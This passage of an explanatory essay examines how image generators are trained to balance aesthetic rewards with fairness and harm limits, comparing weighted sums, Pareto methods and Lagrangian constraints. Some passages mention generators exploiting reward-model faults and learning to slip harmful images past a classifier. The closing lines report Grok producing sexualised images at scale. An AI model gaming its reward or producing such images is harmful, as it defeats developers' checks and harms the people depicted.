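The three classifiers also disagreed about the race of the people in the generated pictures. All three agreed on 53–80% of the pictures that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14–26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. When the researchers counted only pictures on which all three agreed, MultiMaxPO still raised the Fairness Score from 0.28 to 0.70. So classifier error probably doesn't explain the overall gain, though the figures for Indian and Latino people are much less certain. Human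 labels would be a better test, which Onoda and colleagues leave to future work.

### Stereotyped pictures in equal numbers

If a generator showed women in half its pictures of doctors, its Fairness Score for gender would be 1, even if the women were all young and smiling while the men were older and examining patients. Smith and colleagues note more generally that a generator can reach a 50:50 split and still serve one group badly.

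Some rewards might encourage stereotypes. MultiMaxPO gives credit for the picture with the highest classifier score for a group, which will tend to be the most typical one by the classifier's measure. CLIP's descriptions for the category "Black" include "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person", so a picture of a light-skinned Black doctor may get less credit. CLIP also scores the whole picture, because face detectors often failed on the rough pictures made during training, so traditional clothing could raise the score for a group as much as a face could. Onoda and colleagues didn't test for this, but a developer could check whether training makes clothing or skin tone more uniform within each group.

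HoloFair's adjectives detect one kind of stereotype, where a trait such as "poor" in the prompt leads the model to depict a particular group. To detect whether the model depicts groups differently for the same prompt, a developer could compare, for example, how often male and female doctors hold a stethoscope. Combinations such as "female doctor with a stethoscope" could become groups in a set-level reward, but each one requires another classifier and another choice of target.

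Shen and colleagues' method offers some protection because it changes the face more freely than the rest of the picture. When it turns a male doctor into a woman, it is likely to keep the white coat and the position beside the patient. It also preserves pictures that already show the target group, so women whom the original generator depicted in a stereotyped way stay much as they were.

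## How can aesthetic and ethical rewards be raised together?

A developer with an aesthetic reward a and a fairness reward f has to turn them into one training signal. The usual way is a weighted sum,

R = w × a + (1 − w) × f,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. *POET* (2025), a method that trains a network to rewrite prompts, simply adds four scores for image quality, two kinds of match to the prompt, and aesthetics. Weighted sums are easy to use, but the weights depend on the units of the rewards, and some compromises are out of reach whatever the weights.

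### Rewards in different units

Liu and colleagues report PickScores of about 22 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while Chen and colleagues report about 0.21 for the same generator. The scores differ only in scale, by a factor of about 100, but that scale affects how much PickScore counts when it is added to another reward.

If a group of four pictures shows three male doctors and one female doctor, Fair-GRPO's count reward is log(1/3), or −1.10, for each picture of a man and log(3), or 1.10, for the picture of the woman. The table shows the sum of this reward and PickScore, weighted equally.

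| Picture | PickScore | Count reward | Sum | Sum with PickScore divided by 100 | Sum after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 22 | −1.10 | 20.90 | −0.88 | −1.02 |
| Second man | 23 | −1.10 | 21.90 | −0.87 | −0.13 |
| Third man | 24 | −1.10 | 22.90 | −0.86 | 0.76 |
| Woman | 21 | 1.10 | 22.10 | 1.31 | 0.39 |

Changing the scale changes the trade-off, even if the developer leaves the weights the same. On the larger scale, the third man has the highest total and the woman's is barely above average. On the smaller scale, the woman's total is by far the highest, and the men's totals are nearly identical regardless of how good their pictures look.

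Normalising each reward separately within the group, as GRPO does with a single reward, and then adding the results removes the problem. The last column shows that the totals are now the same with either PickScore scale. Golan and colleagues call this late scalarisation. They compared it with adding the rewards first, on a task where users choose between photorealistic pictures and sketches. Both methods could reach a similar range of trade-offs, but adding first tended to give photorealistic pictures even when the weights were set for a mixture.

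Equal weights on normalised rewards still express a value judgement, because they treat one standard deviation of beauty as worth one standard deviation of fairness. That judgement also needs a defence.

Normalising by the group's standard deviation can also distort a count reward. With 18 men and 2 women in a group, each woman's reward is 4.39 higher than each man's. With 11 men and 9 women, the gap is only 0.40, which is appropriate for a small imbalance that may be due to chance. After normalising, the gaps are 3.33 and 2.01, so training still pushes hard on a group that is almost balanced. Dividing by a fixed number, such as a typical standard deviation measured before training, would avoid this.

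### A compromise that no weights select

Now suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1 and the developer can choose among three generators.

| Generator | Aesthetics | Fairness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.7w |

The middle generator beats the first only if w is below 0.43, and beats the third only if w is above 0.57. No weight meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects the middle generator. If it had scored 0.6 on both rewards, the weighted sum would have selected it for any w between 0.43 and 0.57.

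The choice also changes abruptly, from the third generator at a weight of 0.49 to the first at 0.51. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) cites this kind of sensitivity as a reason developers need many training runs to explore the trade-offs.

Missing the middle generator may not matter. If the developer sends each request to the first or third generator at random, the average score is 0.55 on both aesthetics and fairness, which is better than the middle generator on both. This works because the mixture's average score is the average of the two generators' scores, weighted by how often each is used. When only averages matter, a mixture of generators found with the weighted sum can match or beat any generator it misses.

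The average score is often not all that matters. A user who asks for ten images of doctors gets all ten from one generator, so half the users receive sets that score 0.2 for fairness. If every user's set has to score at least 0.4 on both objectives, only the middle generator is acceptable. Averaging also doesn't apply when a hospital needs only one photograph for its home page.

Pooled figures can hide unbalanced sets, just as they can hide stereotyped occupations. If one generator shows 90% men, another shows 90% women and each handles half the requests, the pooled pictures have a Fairness Score of 1, but individual users still get unbalanced sets. Choosing a generator at random for each picture would balance the sets on average, though the pictures in a set might then differ in style.

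### The Pareto front

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. All three generators in the example are on the front, including the one that no choice of weights selects. A fourth that scored 0.4 on aesthetics and 0.5 on fairness would not be on it, because the middle generator scores higher on aesthetics and the same on fairness.

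Golan and colleagues define the front over generators, using each generator's average rewards. Several other methods sort individual pictures by their reward vectors, which list each picture's scores. These methods are harder to apply to representation because no single picture has a Fairness Score. The developer first has to give each picture its own reward for representation, as the count reward does. In the group of four doctors, the front would then consist of the third man and the woman.

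### Selecting and comparing pictures

*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator only on the undominated pictures in each batch. For each reward in turn, the program adds a label for that reward to the prompt, and the generator makes a batch of pictures. All the reward models score the pictures, and the program discards any picture that another dominates. Training then makes the remaining pictures more probable in proportion to the reward named in the label. When someone uses the finished generator, the program adds all the labels to the prompt at once.

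This avoids setting weights by hand, but it doesn't favour compromises. The most attractive picture in a batch is kept however badly it scores on the other rewards, unless another picture is equally attractive. Selection also becomes less strict as the number of rewards grows. In a batch of 16 pictures, about 3.4 are undominated on average with two unrelated rewards, and about 9.5 with four.

*POCA* (2026) uses similar sorting to train generators to put readable text in pictures. Like Parrot, it presents the sorting as an alternative to weighted sums, whose weights are hard to balance.

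CaPO, from an overlapping team, puts the rewards on a common scale before it sorts. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, replace each score with a win rate against other pictures that the original generator made for the same prompt:

calibrated reward of picture i = the average over the other pictures j of 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

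This is the Bradley–Terry formula, and its result always lies between 0 and 1. It treats gaps between scores as log-odds, so the scale of the scores still matters. If a reward model's scores typically differ by 0.01, every win rate will be close to 50%. The developer would have to rescale such a reward before applying the formula.

CaPO then pairs a picture from the upper front with a dominated picture from a lower front and trains the generator to favour the first. The strength of each adjustment depends on the plain average of the calibrated rewards, so this last step again weights the rewards equally.

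Calibration helped even with a single reward. The team trained Stable Diffusion XL to score higher on VILA, an aesthetic scorer, using DPO, an earlier method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. The new pictures beat the original generator's 81.8% of the time on VILA, but only 46.4% of the time on VQAScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. With CaPO, the calibrated method, the figures were 83.1% and 49.6%.

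*BalancedDPO* (2025), also known as BalancedPO, combines reward models by majority vote. Each model's higher score counts as a vote for one of two pictures, and training favours the picture with more votes. The method ignores the size of the scores, so changing a reward's units can't change its vote.

The drawback of combining rewards by vote is that a large difference in score counts no more than a tiny one. Suppose reward models for aesthetics, preference and prompt matching each score a picture that demeans its subject slightly above an alternative, while an ethical reward model scores it far below. The demeaning picture wins by three votes to one. Aesthetic and preference models also tend to share training data and score similar pictures highly, so a majority vote may count the same judgement more than once.

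Majority votes can also contradict one another. If one reward ranks three pictures A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *BalancedDPO* cites Condorcet's majority principle in support of voting, but no single score could reproduce this cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

### Moving a batch towards the front

Some prompts allow higher reward scores than others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that using a single target for every prompt therefore leads to over-optimisation, because for some prompts the generator can reach the target only by exploiting faults in a reward model.

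In their account, the usual loss is a constant minus the weighted rewards. The constant can't be the culprit, since it has no effect on the slope that training follows. The argument works better as a complaint that ordinary reward training has no stopping point. Their method supplies one for each prompt:

1. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt. Four reward models score them, and the program stores the undominated reward vectors as that prompt's front.
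2. During training, the generator makes new pictures, and the program finds those that the front dominates.
3. Optimal transport matches these pictures to points on the front so that the total squared distance is as small as possible.
4. Training reduces that distance by following its slope back through the reward models and the last two steps of making each picture.
5. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks sample pictures for visible damage. If it finds any, the program drops the reward that it identifies as the cause and goes back to an earlier version of the generator.
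6. Once the remaining rewards seem stable, better pictures from the current batch replace the stored front as targets.

Suppose two new pictures score (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3), and the front contains (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.5). Matching them in that order gives a total squared distance of 0.40, while swapping the targets gives 0.72. The program therefore chooses the first matching, and each picture moves towards the closer trade-off.

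Distance, like a sum, depends on the units of each reward. For one prompt during training, the standard deviation was 0.09 for scores from a reward called ICT and 0.0006 for scores from another called HP. A typical difference in ICT would therefore add 22,500 times as much to the squared distance as a typical difference in HP, so a developer would need to normalise the scores first.

The four rewards were CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP. Based on the checks, the program dropped HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP, which members of the same team had developed. The researchers call these two "strong" because they predicted people's choices best in a test that partly used Pick-High, a dataset from the team's earlier work.

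The experiment compared the method with training on a single reward, training on a weighted sum of rewards, and rewarded soups, which average separately trained networks. The table gives the share of each method's pictures that did better or worse than those from the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo.

| Method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four | Better on CLIP |
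|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% | 44.30% |
| Weighted sum (2:3:2:3) | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% | 46.51% |
| Rewarded soup, equal weights | 27.02% | 11.15% | 3.74% | 42.16% |
| Optimal transport | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% | 43.63% |

If training had changed nothing and the rewards were unrelated, about 25% of pictures would do better on both of two rewards by chance, and about 6% on all four. The weighted sum and the soup were therefore barely above chance on ICT and HP. Optimal transport did much better, but its pictures still matched their prompts less well as measured by CLIP, which the program had dropped.

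Some of the figures in the comparison are inconsistent. The generator trained on HP alone did better on ICT for 52.45% of pictures and on HP for 90.26%, so at least 42.71% must have done better on both, but the reported figure is 36.15%. If 36.15% is the mistake, optimal transport leads HP alone by at most about 5 percentage points, rather than nearly 12.

The weighted sums may also have been weak baselines. Even when ICT and HP had four times the weight of the other rewards, the resulting pictures scored better on HPS 80% of the time and on HP only 57% of the time. HPS scores varied more than ten times as much as HP scores, so if the sums used raw scores, as the paper's formula suggests, a fourfold weight couldn't offset that difference. A comparison with sums of normalised scores would be more informative.

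People's judgements are better evidence that the method works. Ten annotators compared pictures generated from 300 prompts, judging how well they matched the prompt and how appealing they looked. They preferred optimal transport to the weighted sum in 79.57% of comparisons, to the original generator in 76.34%, and to HP alone in 61.29%.

### Choosing the trade-off after training

The methods so far produce a generator with a fixed trade-off, apart from some control through Parrot's labels. Rame and colleagues postpone the choice. They train one copy of a network for each reward, all from the same starting point, and then average the networks' adjustable settings:

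θ = λ × θ₁ + (1 − λ) × θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two networks, and λ sets the trade-off. Choosing a different λ requires no further training.

This is surprising, because averaging the settings of two unrelated networks would normally ruin both. The method relies on the hypothesis that networks trained from a shared start stay close enough that, on each reward, the averaged network scores at least the mean of their two scores. Choosing between the two networks at random would already achieve that mean on average. If the hypothesis holds, a soup of the first and third generators in the earlier example would score at least 0.55 on both objectives, and every user would get the same network.

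The experiments mostly support this. With rewards for the completeness and factual accuracy of news summaries, soups traced nearly the same front as separate weighted-sum runs. The soups did slightly worse on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. The comparison by Ba and colleagues is less favourable, but its soups gave odd results. One soup gave no weight to the HPS-trained network and still beat the original generator on HPS 83% of the time, although the two networks it supposedly combined did so only 49% and 57% of the time.

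ParetoSlider, from Golan and colleagues, needs only one network, which receives the desired trade-off as an input alongside the prompt. For each prompt in a training round, the program draws random reward weights, with extra probability on extremes such as putting all the weight on one reward. The generator makes a group of pictures from the prompt and those weights. The program scores the pictures on each reward, normalises each reward's scores separately and computes a DiffusionNFT loss for each reward. It then sums the weighted losses and adds a KL penalty. The network thus learns how different weights should change a picture, and users can later set the weights with a slider.

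The main text-to-image experiment rewarded photorealism and sketch style. Golan and colleagues compared the results using hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a method's results match or beat. For the three generators in the earlier example, this area is 0.41. Removing the middle generator reduces it to 0.32, so a compromise can increase hypervolume even if no choice of weights would make it the top-scoring option.

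| Method | Trade-offs tested | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 5 | 0.870 |
| Rewriting the prompt | 3 | 0.827 |
| FlowMulti, which selects undominated pictures | 1 | 0.683 |
| Five generators with fixed weights | 5 | 0.435 |

The comparison used 100 prompts and different scorers from those used in training, so over-optimisation is less likely to inflate the result. But adding a trade-off can only increase hypervolume, so FlowMulti, which had only one, was at a disadvantage. Rewriting the prompt came close with three trade-offs and no training. If users can describe what they want in words, a slider adds less than the comparison with fixed weights suggests.

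ParetoSlider was tested on image editing with two rewards, one for following the instruction and one for preserving the original picture. Its hypervolume was 0.574, compared with 0.561 for adjusting an existing control on how strongly the prompt guides the generator, and 0.516 for five fixed-weight generators. The 0.013 lead over the existing control is so small that it could be chance.

### Which experiments included an ethical reward?

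The methods in this section could in principle combine beauty with fairness, but their image experiments mostly combine several measures of beauty, preference and prompt matching. Two other recent examples do the same. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained with Flow-GRPO on several reward models, and *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) gives no reward to pictures that match their prompts too poorly.

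| Work | Rewards in the image experiments |
|---|---|
| Parrot | Aesthetics, human preference, match to the prompt, positive emotion |
| CaPO | Human preference, match to the prompt, aesthetics |
| Ba and colleagues | Two scores for match to the prompt, two for human preference |
| Rame and colleagues | Two aesthetic scores |
| Golan and colleagues | Visual styles; for editing, following instructions and preserving the original |
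| *POCA* | Correct text, aesthetics |
| *POET* | Image quality, two kinds of match to the prompt, aesthetics |
| *JoyAI-Image* | Rewards including aesthetics and match to the prompt |
| *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* | Aesthetics, match to the prompt |

None of these lists a separate ethical objective. ImageReward comes closest among preference scores, because Xu and colleagues had annotators rate harmlessness, but it gives a single score, so a developer can't trade harmlessness against beauty. Parrot's reward for positive emotion might even work against fair depiction if it favours smiling people regardless of the prompt.

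Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO provide ethical rewards. Their results show that representation can improve without an obvious loss of measured quality, but not how much beauty would be lost with each further step towards balanced representation.

Success in combining aesthetic and preference rewards is weak evidence that aesthetics and fairness can be raised together. Aesthetic and preference scores often rise together, so combining them is a fairly easy test. Both are also computed for one picture at a time, while representation depends on a set of pictures. ParetoSlider already generates groups of pictures with the same prompt and weights, so it could probably use a reward computed over a set, but this is untested.

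Some methods might treat an ethical reward as a fault. Ba and colleagues call a reward "weak" if it predicts people's preferences poorly, and drop it if it seems to damage the pictures. There is no reason to expect a fairness reward to predict which of two portraits people prefer. If it caused visible damage, their program would remove it and continue with the other rewards, as it did with CLIP.

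A direct test would be to train the same generator with an aesthetic reward and a count reward at several relative weights. People and independent classifiers could then judge the pictures, which would show at least roughly how much beauty the generator can achieve at each level of balanced representation.

### The price of a choice

Such a front would be useful because the trade-off between objectives can change sharply. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone, the first 200 steps raised its CLIP score by 3.4% and lowered both preference scores, HPS and HP, by less than 0.1%. By step 400, the CLIP score was up by 7.3%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. A developer who saw these figures could readily accept the early gain and consider more carefully whether the later one justified the drop in preference scores.

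The measured trade-off is only as reliable as the scores, though. If an aesthetic reward model scores pictures of male doctors 0.2 higher than equally good pictures of female doctors, raising women's share from 12% to 50% lowers the average score by 0.076. On a graph, the reward model's bias would look like a loss of aesthetic quality caused by fairness.

The trade-off between the two rewards can also change with the technology. Rame and colleagues note that the true Pareto front is unknown in practice, and that better data or training methods could improve on known results. A conflict between beauty and fairness may therefore come from a particular generator rather than from the objectives themselves.

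Even an accurate Pareto front doesn't determine which trade-off to choose. It excludes only generators that another generator beats on one objective without doing worse on the others. A generator that makes beautiful pictures of doctors, all of them male, can still be on the front if every fairer generator makes slightly less attractive pictures.

An automatic rule for choosing a generator would only move the decision to another step, such as choosing the scale for each objective. Suppose the developer picks whichever of the three generators is closest to a perfect score on both objectives, which is the middle one. If the developer measures aesthetics from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the same rule picks the first, because the distance in aesthetics now far outweighs the distance in fairness.

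Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-off before training shifts the responsibility to engineers and makes the choice less transparent. Letting people choose a trade-off after training makes the decision easier to see and dispute. But a developer may let users choose between a photograph and a sketch and still not want them to set the weight on demeaning portrayals to zero. A more precise graph of the front also won't help someone who thinks that two points on it are neither equal nor ranked, which Chang's argument allows.

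## Should ethical requirements be limits instead of terms in a sum?

Suppose a developer trains a generator on an aesthetic score, minus a penalty of 2 for any picture that demeans the person in it. If a respectful portrait of a doctor scores 6 for beauty and a demeaning one scores 9, the demeaning one totals 7 and training favours it. A penalty of 4 would reverse the order, but a demeaning picture that scored 11 for beauty would still come out ahead. In a weighted sum, a demeaning picture that is beautiful enough can outscore a respectful one unless the penalty exceeds every possible difference in beauty.

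Many people think beauty is the wrong thing to set against this harm, since the person whom the picture demeans gains nothing from its lighting. Robert Nozick developed a well-known version of this thought in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which distinguishes goals from side constraints. A goal is a result to bring about, while a side constraint rules out certain actions whatever they would achieve. If respect for rights is only a goal, violating one person's rights may be justified when it prevents five similar violations. Nozick thought it was a side constraint, which forbids the violation even then, so on his view a developer may not demean one person to please a thousand viewers.

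In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls put principles of justice in a lexical order, like that of a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. Basic liberties come first, so a society may not trade them for economic gains. A lexical order for pictures would rank them first by harm, and by beauty only when they are equally harmful.

Rawls saw that when principles are strictly ranked, the later ones never come into play unless the first makes definite demands that people can fully meet. If pictures were ranked first by a classifier's harm score and then by beauty, a portrait scoring 0.011 would beat one scoring 0.012 even if it was much uglier. A limit avoids this, because every picture with a harm score below, say, 0.1 is acceptable and the most beautiful of them can be chosen.

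### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists hold that the right choice is the one with the best results. They can agree that demeaning images are very bad but ask why a developer shouldn't do whatever leads to the fewest. To test a filter, someone may have to generate demeaning images on purpose. A strict side constraint against generating demeaning images would forbid the test even if it prevented thousands of them later. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler raised the general puzzle that it seems odd to forbid a violation that would prevent more violations of the same kind.

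Risk is another difficulty for strict constraints. Any generator that depicts people has some chance of producing a demeaning image, so a ban on all such risk would ban the generator. Once a developer accepts a small risk, someone has to decide how small, and the generator's benefits seem relevant to that decision. Nozick himself left open whether side constraints could be violated to avert a catastrophe.

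These objections are stronger against an absolute ban than against a limit on avoidable harm. A developer who tolerates demeaning images because they score well for beauty isn't preventing anything worse. Consequentialists also have a practical reason to favour limits here, because training exploits errors in an aesthetic score. If a high score can offset harm, then a score that is high only because of an error can offset it too.

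### A price that rises until the limit is met

To write the limit as a constraint, give every image y a cost c, which is 1 if the image is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The developer then looks for the generator that maximises

E[r] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to E[c] ≤ L,

where L is the largest acceptable share of harmful images and the other symbols mean the same as before.

The usual way to solve this problem replaces the limit with a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Training raises r − λ × c, and the price rises until the average cost meets the limit. For any given price, the best distribution has the same form as before:

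p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp((r − λ × c)/β) / Z(x).

For example, let harmless images have a reward of 1 and harmful ones a reward of 2. The original generator produces each kind half the time, and β is 1. Training on the reward alone multiplies the odds of a harmful image by exp(2 − 1), or about 2.7, so 73% of the images become harmful. With the price included, the odds are exp(1 − λ). A limit of 5% requires odds of 5 to 95, so

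1 − λ = log(5/95) = −2.94,

which gives a price of about 3.94.

| Largest acceptable share of harmful images | Price |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 |
| 20% | 2.39 |
| 5% | 3.94 |
| 1% | 5.60 |
| 0.1% | 7.91 |
| 0% | No finite price is high enough |

The penalty is zero when the limit is 80%, because training on the reward alone already meets that limit. For the strictest limits in the table, each tenfold cut in the allowed share adds about 2.3 to the penalty.

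A real generator has no such simple formula, so the program has to find the price by trial. After each round it measures the average harm and sets

new λ = old λ + η × (average harm − L),

or zero if that would be negative, where η sets the size of the change. If η is 5 in the example and the generator reaches its optimum in each round, the first update raises the price from 0 to 3.41. The share of harmful images falls from 73% to 8.3%. The second update raises the price to 3.57 and the share falls to 7.1%. The changes get smaller as the price approaches 3.94.

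Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a faster search in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They prove that raising the multiplier never increases the average harm of the best distribution, so a program can try a value, check whether it is too high or too low, and keep halving the range. They also call the multiplier a "shadow price" for harmfulness. In the example, relaxing the limit from 5% to 6% would raise the best achievable value of the objective by about 0.04, or one hundredth of the multiplier.

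### Separate judgements of quality and harm

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, made this approach popular. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains that Safe RLHF trains a reward model on data about which of two answers people find more helpful, and a cost model on separate data about which they find more harmful. Reinforcement learning then raises r − λ × c, where r is the reward and c the cost, while the program adjusts the weight λ. ImageReward, by contrast, learned from rankings in which annotators had already mixed harmlessness with quality.

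Comparisons alone are not enough to enforce a limit on average cost, because they determine only the differences between costs, not whether the average is above or below zero. Annotators therefore also have to say whether each answer is unsafe. In Du and colleagues' version, the probability that an annotator calls an answer unsafe is 1/(1 + exp(−c)), where c is the answer's cost, so half the annotators would call an answer with zero cost unsafe.

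Averaging such costs also lets very safe answers offset dangerous ones. If nine answers each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero, so the group meets a limit of zero. Yet about 27% of annotators would call each of the nine unsafe, and practically all of them would call the tenth unsafe. Counting every output as either harmful or harmless, as in the image example, prevents this.

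### Experiments with language models

Safe RLHF trains three networks: the reward model, the cost model and the language model itself. Du and colleagues train only two. They first train a language model on the helpfulness choices, then train a second model on the harm choices, using the first model's probabilities to work out how helpful each answer is.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter language model, using questions from the Safe RLHF dataset and from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, it achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than the competing methods. On the Safe RLHF questions, it did worse than the model trained with Safe RLHF, which needs much more memory.

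In most versions of the method, Du and colleagues fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes the objective an ordinary weighted sum and does not enforce a limit. One version adjusted λ instead. It started from the model trained with λ at 2 and improved on it considerably with less than an hour of further training. However, the cost model used to guide the adjustment and the one used to score the results both came from the Safe RLHF team, so they may share some of the same errors.

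Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. They use a small set of prompts to find the penalty weight λ, then generate several answers to each new prompt and return the one with the highest r − λ × c. For a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, they found a λ of 0.6. On the test prompts, answers chosen with a lower λ broke the limit, while those chosen with a higher λ met it but were less helpful than necessary.

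A second evaluation was less clear. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, rated answers to 1,024 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the selected answers were nearly the same whether the penalty weight on harm was zero, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini did not separate the two qualities well, because its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for dedicated reward and cost models. They recommend relying on the dedicated models.

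Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. When they instead used the penalty weight to guide the answer word by word, the same judge's harm ratings did fall as the weight rose. So the judge could detect some improvements in harmlessness, and the selected answers may have improved less than the cost model's scores suggested. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

### What people have to specify

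At the optimum, a limit corresponds to some weight. A developer who trained the example generator on r − 3.94 × c from the start would get exactly the same distribution as one who set a limit of 5%. This supports the consequentialist's suspicion that a limit on average harm is implicitly a trade-off.

People outside the company can understand a limit such as "at most 5% of these images may be demeaning", dispute it, and check it by counting. If the requirement is instead a term in a sum, few people could say whether the penalty for a demeaning image should be 3.94 or 2.39 units of reward, although the first allows 5% of the images to be demeaning and the second allows 20%.

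A limit also continues to hold when the reward changes. If a new aesthetic model gave harmful images a reward of 4 instead of 2, the old penalty of 3.94 would let their share rise to 28%. With a limit, the penalty would rise to 5.94 and the share would stay at 5%. This alone gives developers who often update the reward model a good reason to prefer a limit.

The exact match between limits and weights holds when training can produce any distribution of images, including mixtures. It can fail when a developer is choosing among a few finished generators. In the earlier example of three generators, no weights select the middle one, which scored 0.5 on both rewards, but the rule "maximise aesthetics among generators that score at least 0.4 for fairness" does. Du and colleagues note that the mathematics is also harder for real networks, which can't represent every distribution, so the match may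 be only approximate.

### An average is not a promise about each image

A generator that meets the 5% limit produces about 50,000 harmful images in every million. Such a limit is very different from Nozick's side constraints. It only keeps the total number of violations low, which is closer to the goal-based view he rejected, and it does not protect the people who appear in those 50,000 images.

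The harm can also fall on one group. If 19 of 20 prompts never led to a demeaning image but the twentieth, "a doctor wearing a headscarf", always did, the average rate would be exactly 5%. To keep the average from hiding this, the developer could set a separate limit for each group of prompts, each with its own penalty weight.

Du and colleagues state the stricter requirement, that every possible output must have an acceptable cost. This is hard to solve with neural networks, so they limit the average cost instead, as earlier researchers did.

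Sometimes a limit should apply to an average. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network whose users interfere with one another. No single power allocation gives every user enough, but alternating between several can do so on average. If each allocation had to satisfy every user, the problem would have no solution.

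Representation has the same structure, because the share of women can only be measured across many pictures. In the earlier example, where pictures of men scored 0.2 higher and β was 0.1, training on the aesthetic reward left women in 12% of the pictures. Requiring women in at least 40% would add a bonus of about 0.16 to each picture of a woman. The program would calculate this bonus automatically and update it whenever the aesthetic reward changed. It would still need a separate bonus for each prompt, because otherwise extra female nurses could make up for missing female doctors.

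Hadou and colleagues adjust the penalty weight while a diffusion model is generating. The network takes the current penalty weight as an input, much as ParetoSlider takes reward weights. At each step, it removes some noise from a group of samples and estimates what the finished samples will be. The program then measures how far the average of these estimates is from the limit, and changes the penalty weight before the next step.

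In tests on wireless networks, investment portfolios and other tasks, this method matched an improved version of an earlier one with less than a tenth as many rounds of training. None of the tests used images. Two problems would need work before a developer could use the method for pictures of people. A harm classifier would have to judge rough estimates of unfinished pictures, and the method's optimum starts from a uniform distribution instead of an existing image generator's distribution.

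### Enforcing a limit on every image

Researchers can guarantee some properties of every output. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) requires samples to satisfy linear equations, such as a fixed total for certain pixel values. In its experiments on small photographs, ordinary diffusion models rarely satisfied the equations, even though all their training data did. The new method satisfied them every time. It can't guarantee that an image isn't demeaning, because nobody has an equation for that.

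A developer could instead withhold the reward from harmful images. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, a method for rewriting prompts, has a gate of this kind for images that match the prompt too poorly. For all other images, the reward is

match × exp(gain in aesthetic score),

so beauty counts only once the image has passed the gate.

How well a similar gate for harm would work depends on the training method. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* aims to produce outputs in proportion to their reward, so an output with zero reward should never appear. With a KL penalty, outputs with zero reward can still appear. If harmful images in the main example got a reward of 0 and harmless ones kept their reward of 1, the best generator would still make harmful images 27% of the time.

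The remaining option is to check each finished image and discard those that fail. Real checks make mistakes, so the number of harmful images that get through still depends on how many the generator produces. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of harmful images and wrongly block 2% of harmless ones.

| Harmful images before the check | Harmful images among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 73% (trained on the reward alone) | 22% |
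| 5% (trained with the limit) | 0.5% |

The two methods therefore work best together. The figures assume that the classifier misses the same proportion of harmful images from both generators. If the same classifier had also measured harm during training, the generator might have learned to make the harmful images that the classifier misses, so it is safer to use different classifiers for training and checking.

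### How a program scores harm in one image

To build such a classifier, a developer shows people images and asks whether each one is, for example, sexual, hateful or degrading. A network learns to predict the answers and outputs a probability for each category. The developer can use the probability as the cost, or choose a threshold and count every image with a higher probability as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful images but also blocks more harmless ones.

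This choice is harder when harms are rare, because even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless images. If 100 images in 100,000 are harmful, a classifier that blocks 95% of them and 1% of the rest will block 95 harmful images and 999 harmless ones. More than 90% of the blocked images would then be mistakes, although the classifier is right about 99% of the time.

The classifier may also have seen few examples of the harm it is meant to detect. Developers can train it on many examples of explicit nudity, but an image can demean someone through a pose or a comparison that appears nowhere in the training data.

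Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others, and an ethical limit can then make representation worse. A filter that blocks 20% of pictures of female swimmers and 5% of pictures of male ones would reduce women's share of the remaining pictures from 50% to 46%.

If a judge of images conflates quality with harm, as GPT-4o-mini did in its ratings, it may rate a polished picture as less harmful than a crude one with the same content. Beauty would then offset harm within the cost model, even though the developer had kept the two scores separate.

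Whether an image is harmful can depend on facts that aren't in the image. The same realistic nude could show an invented person, someone who agreed to the picture, or someone who doesn't know it exists.

### A limit set by law

Consent is central to a ban in the European Union's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the ban after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. Grok was making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January 2026, according to Euronews (2026).

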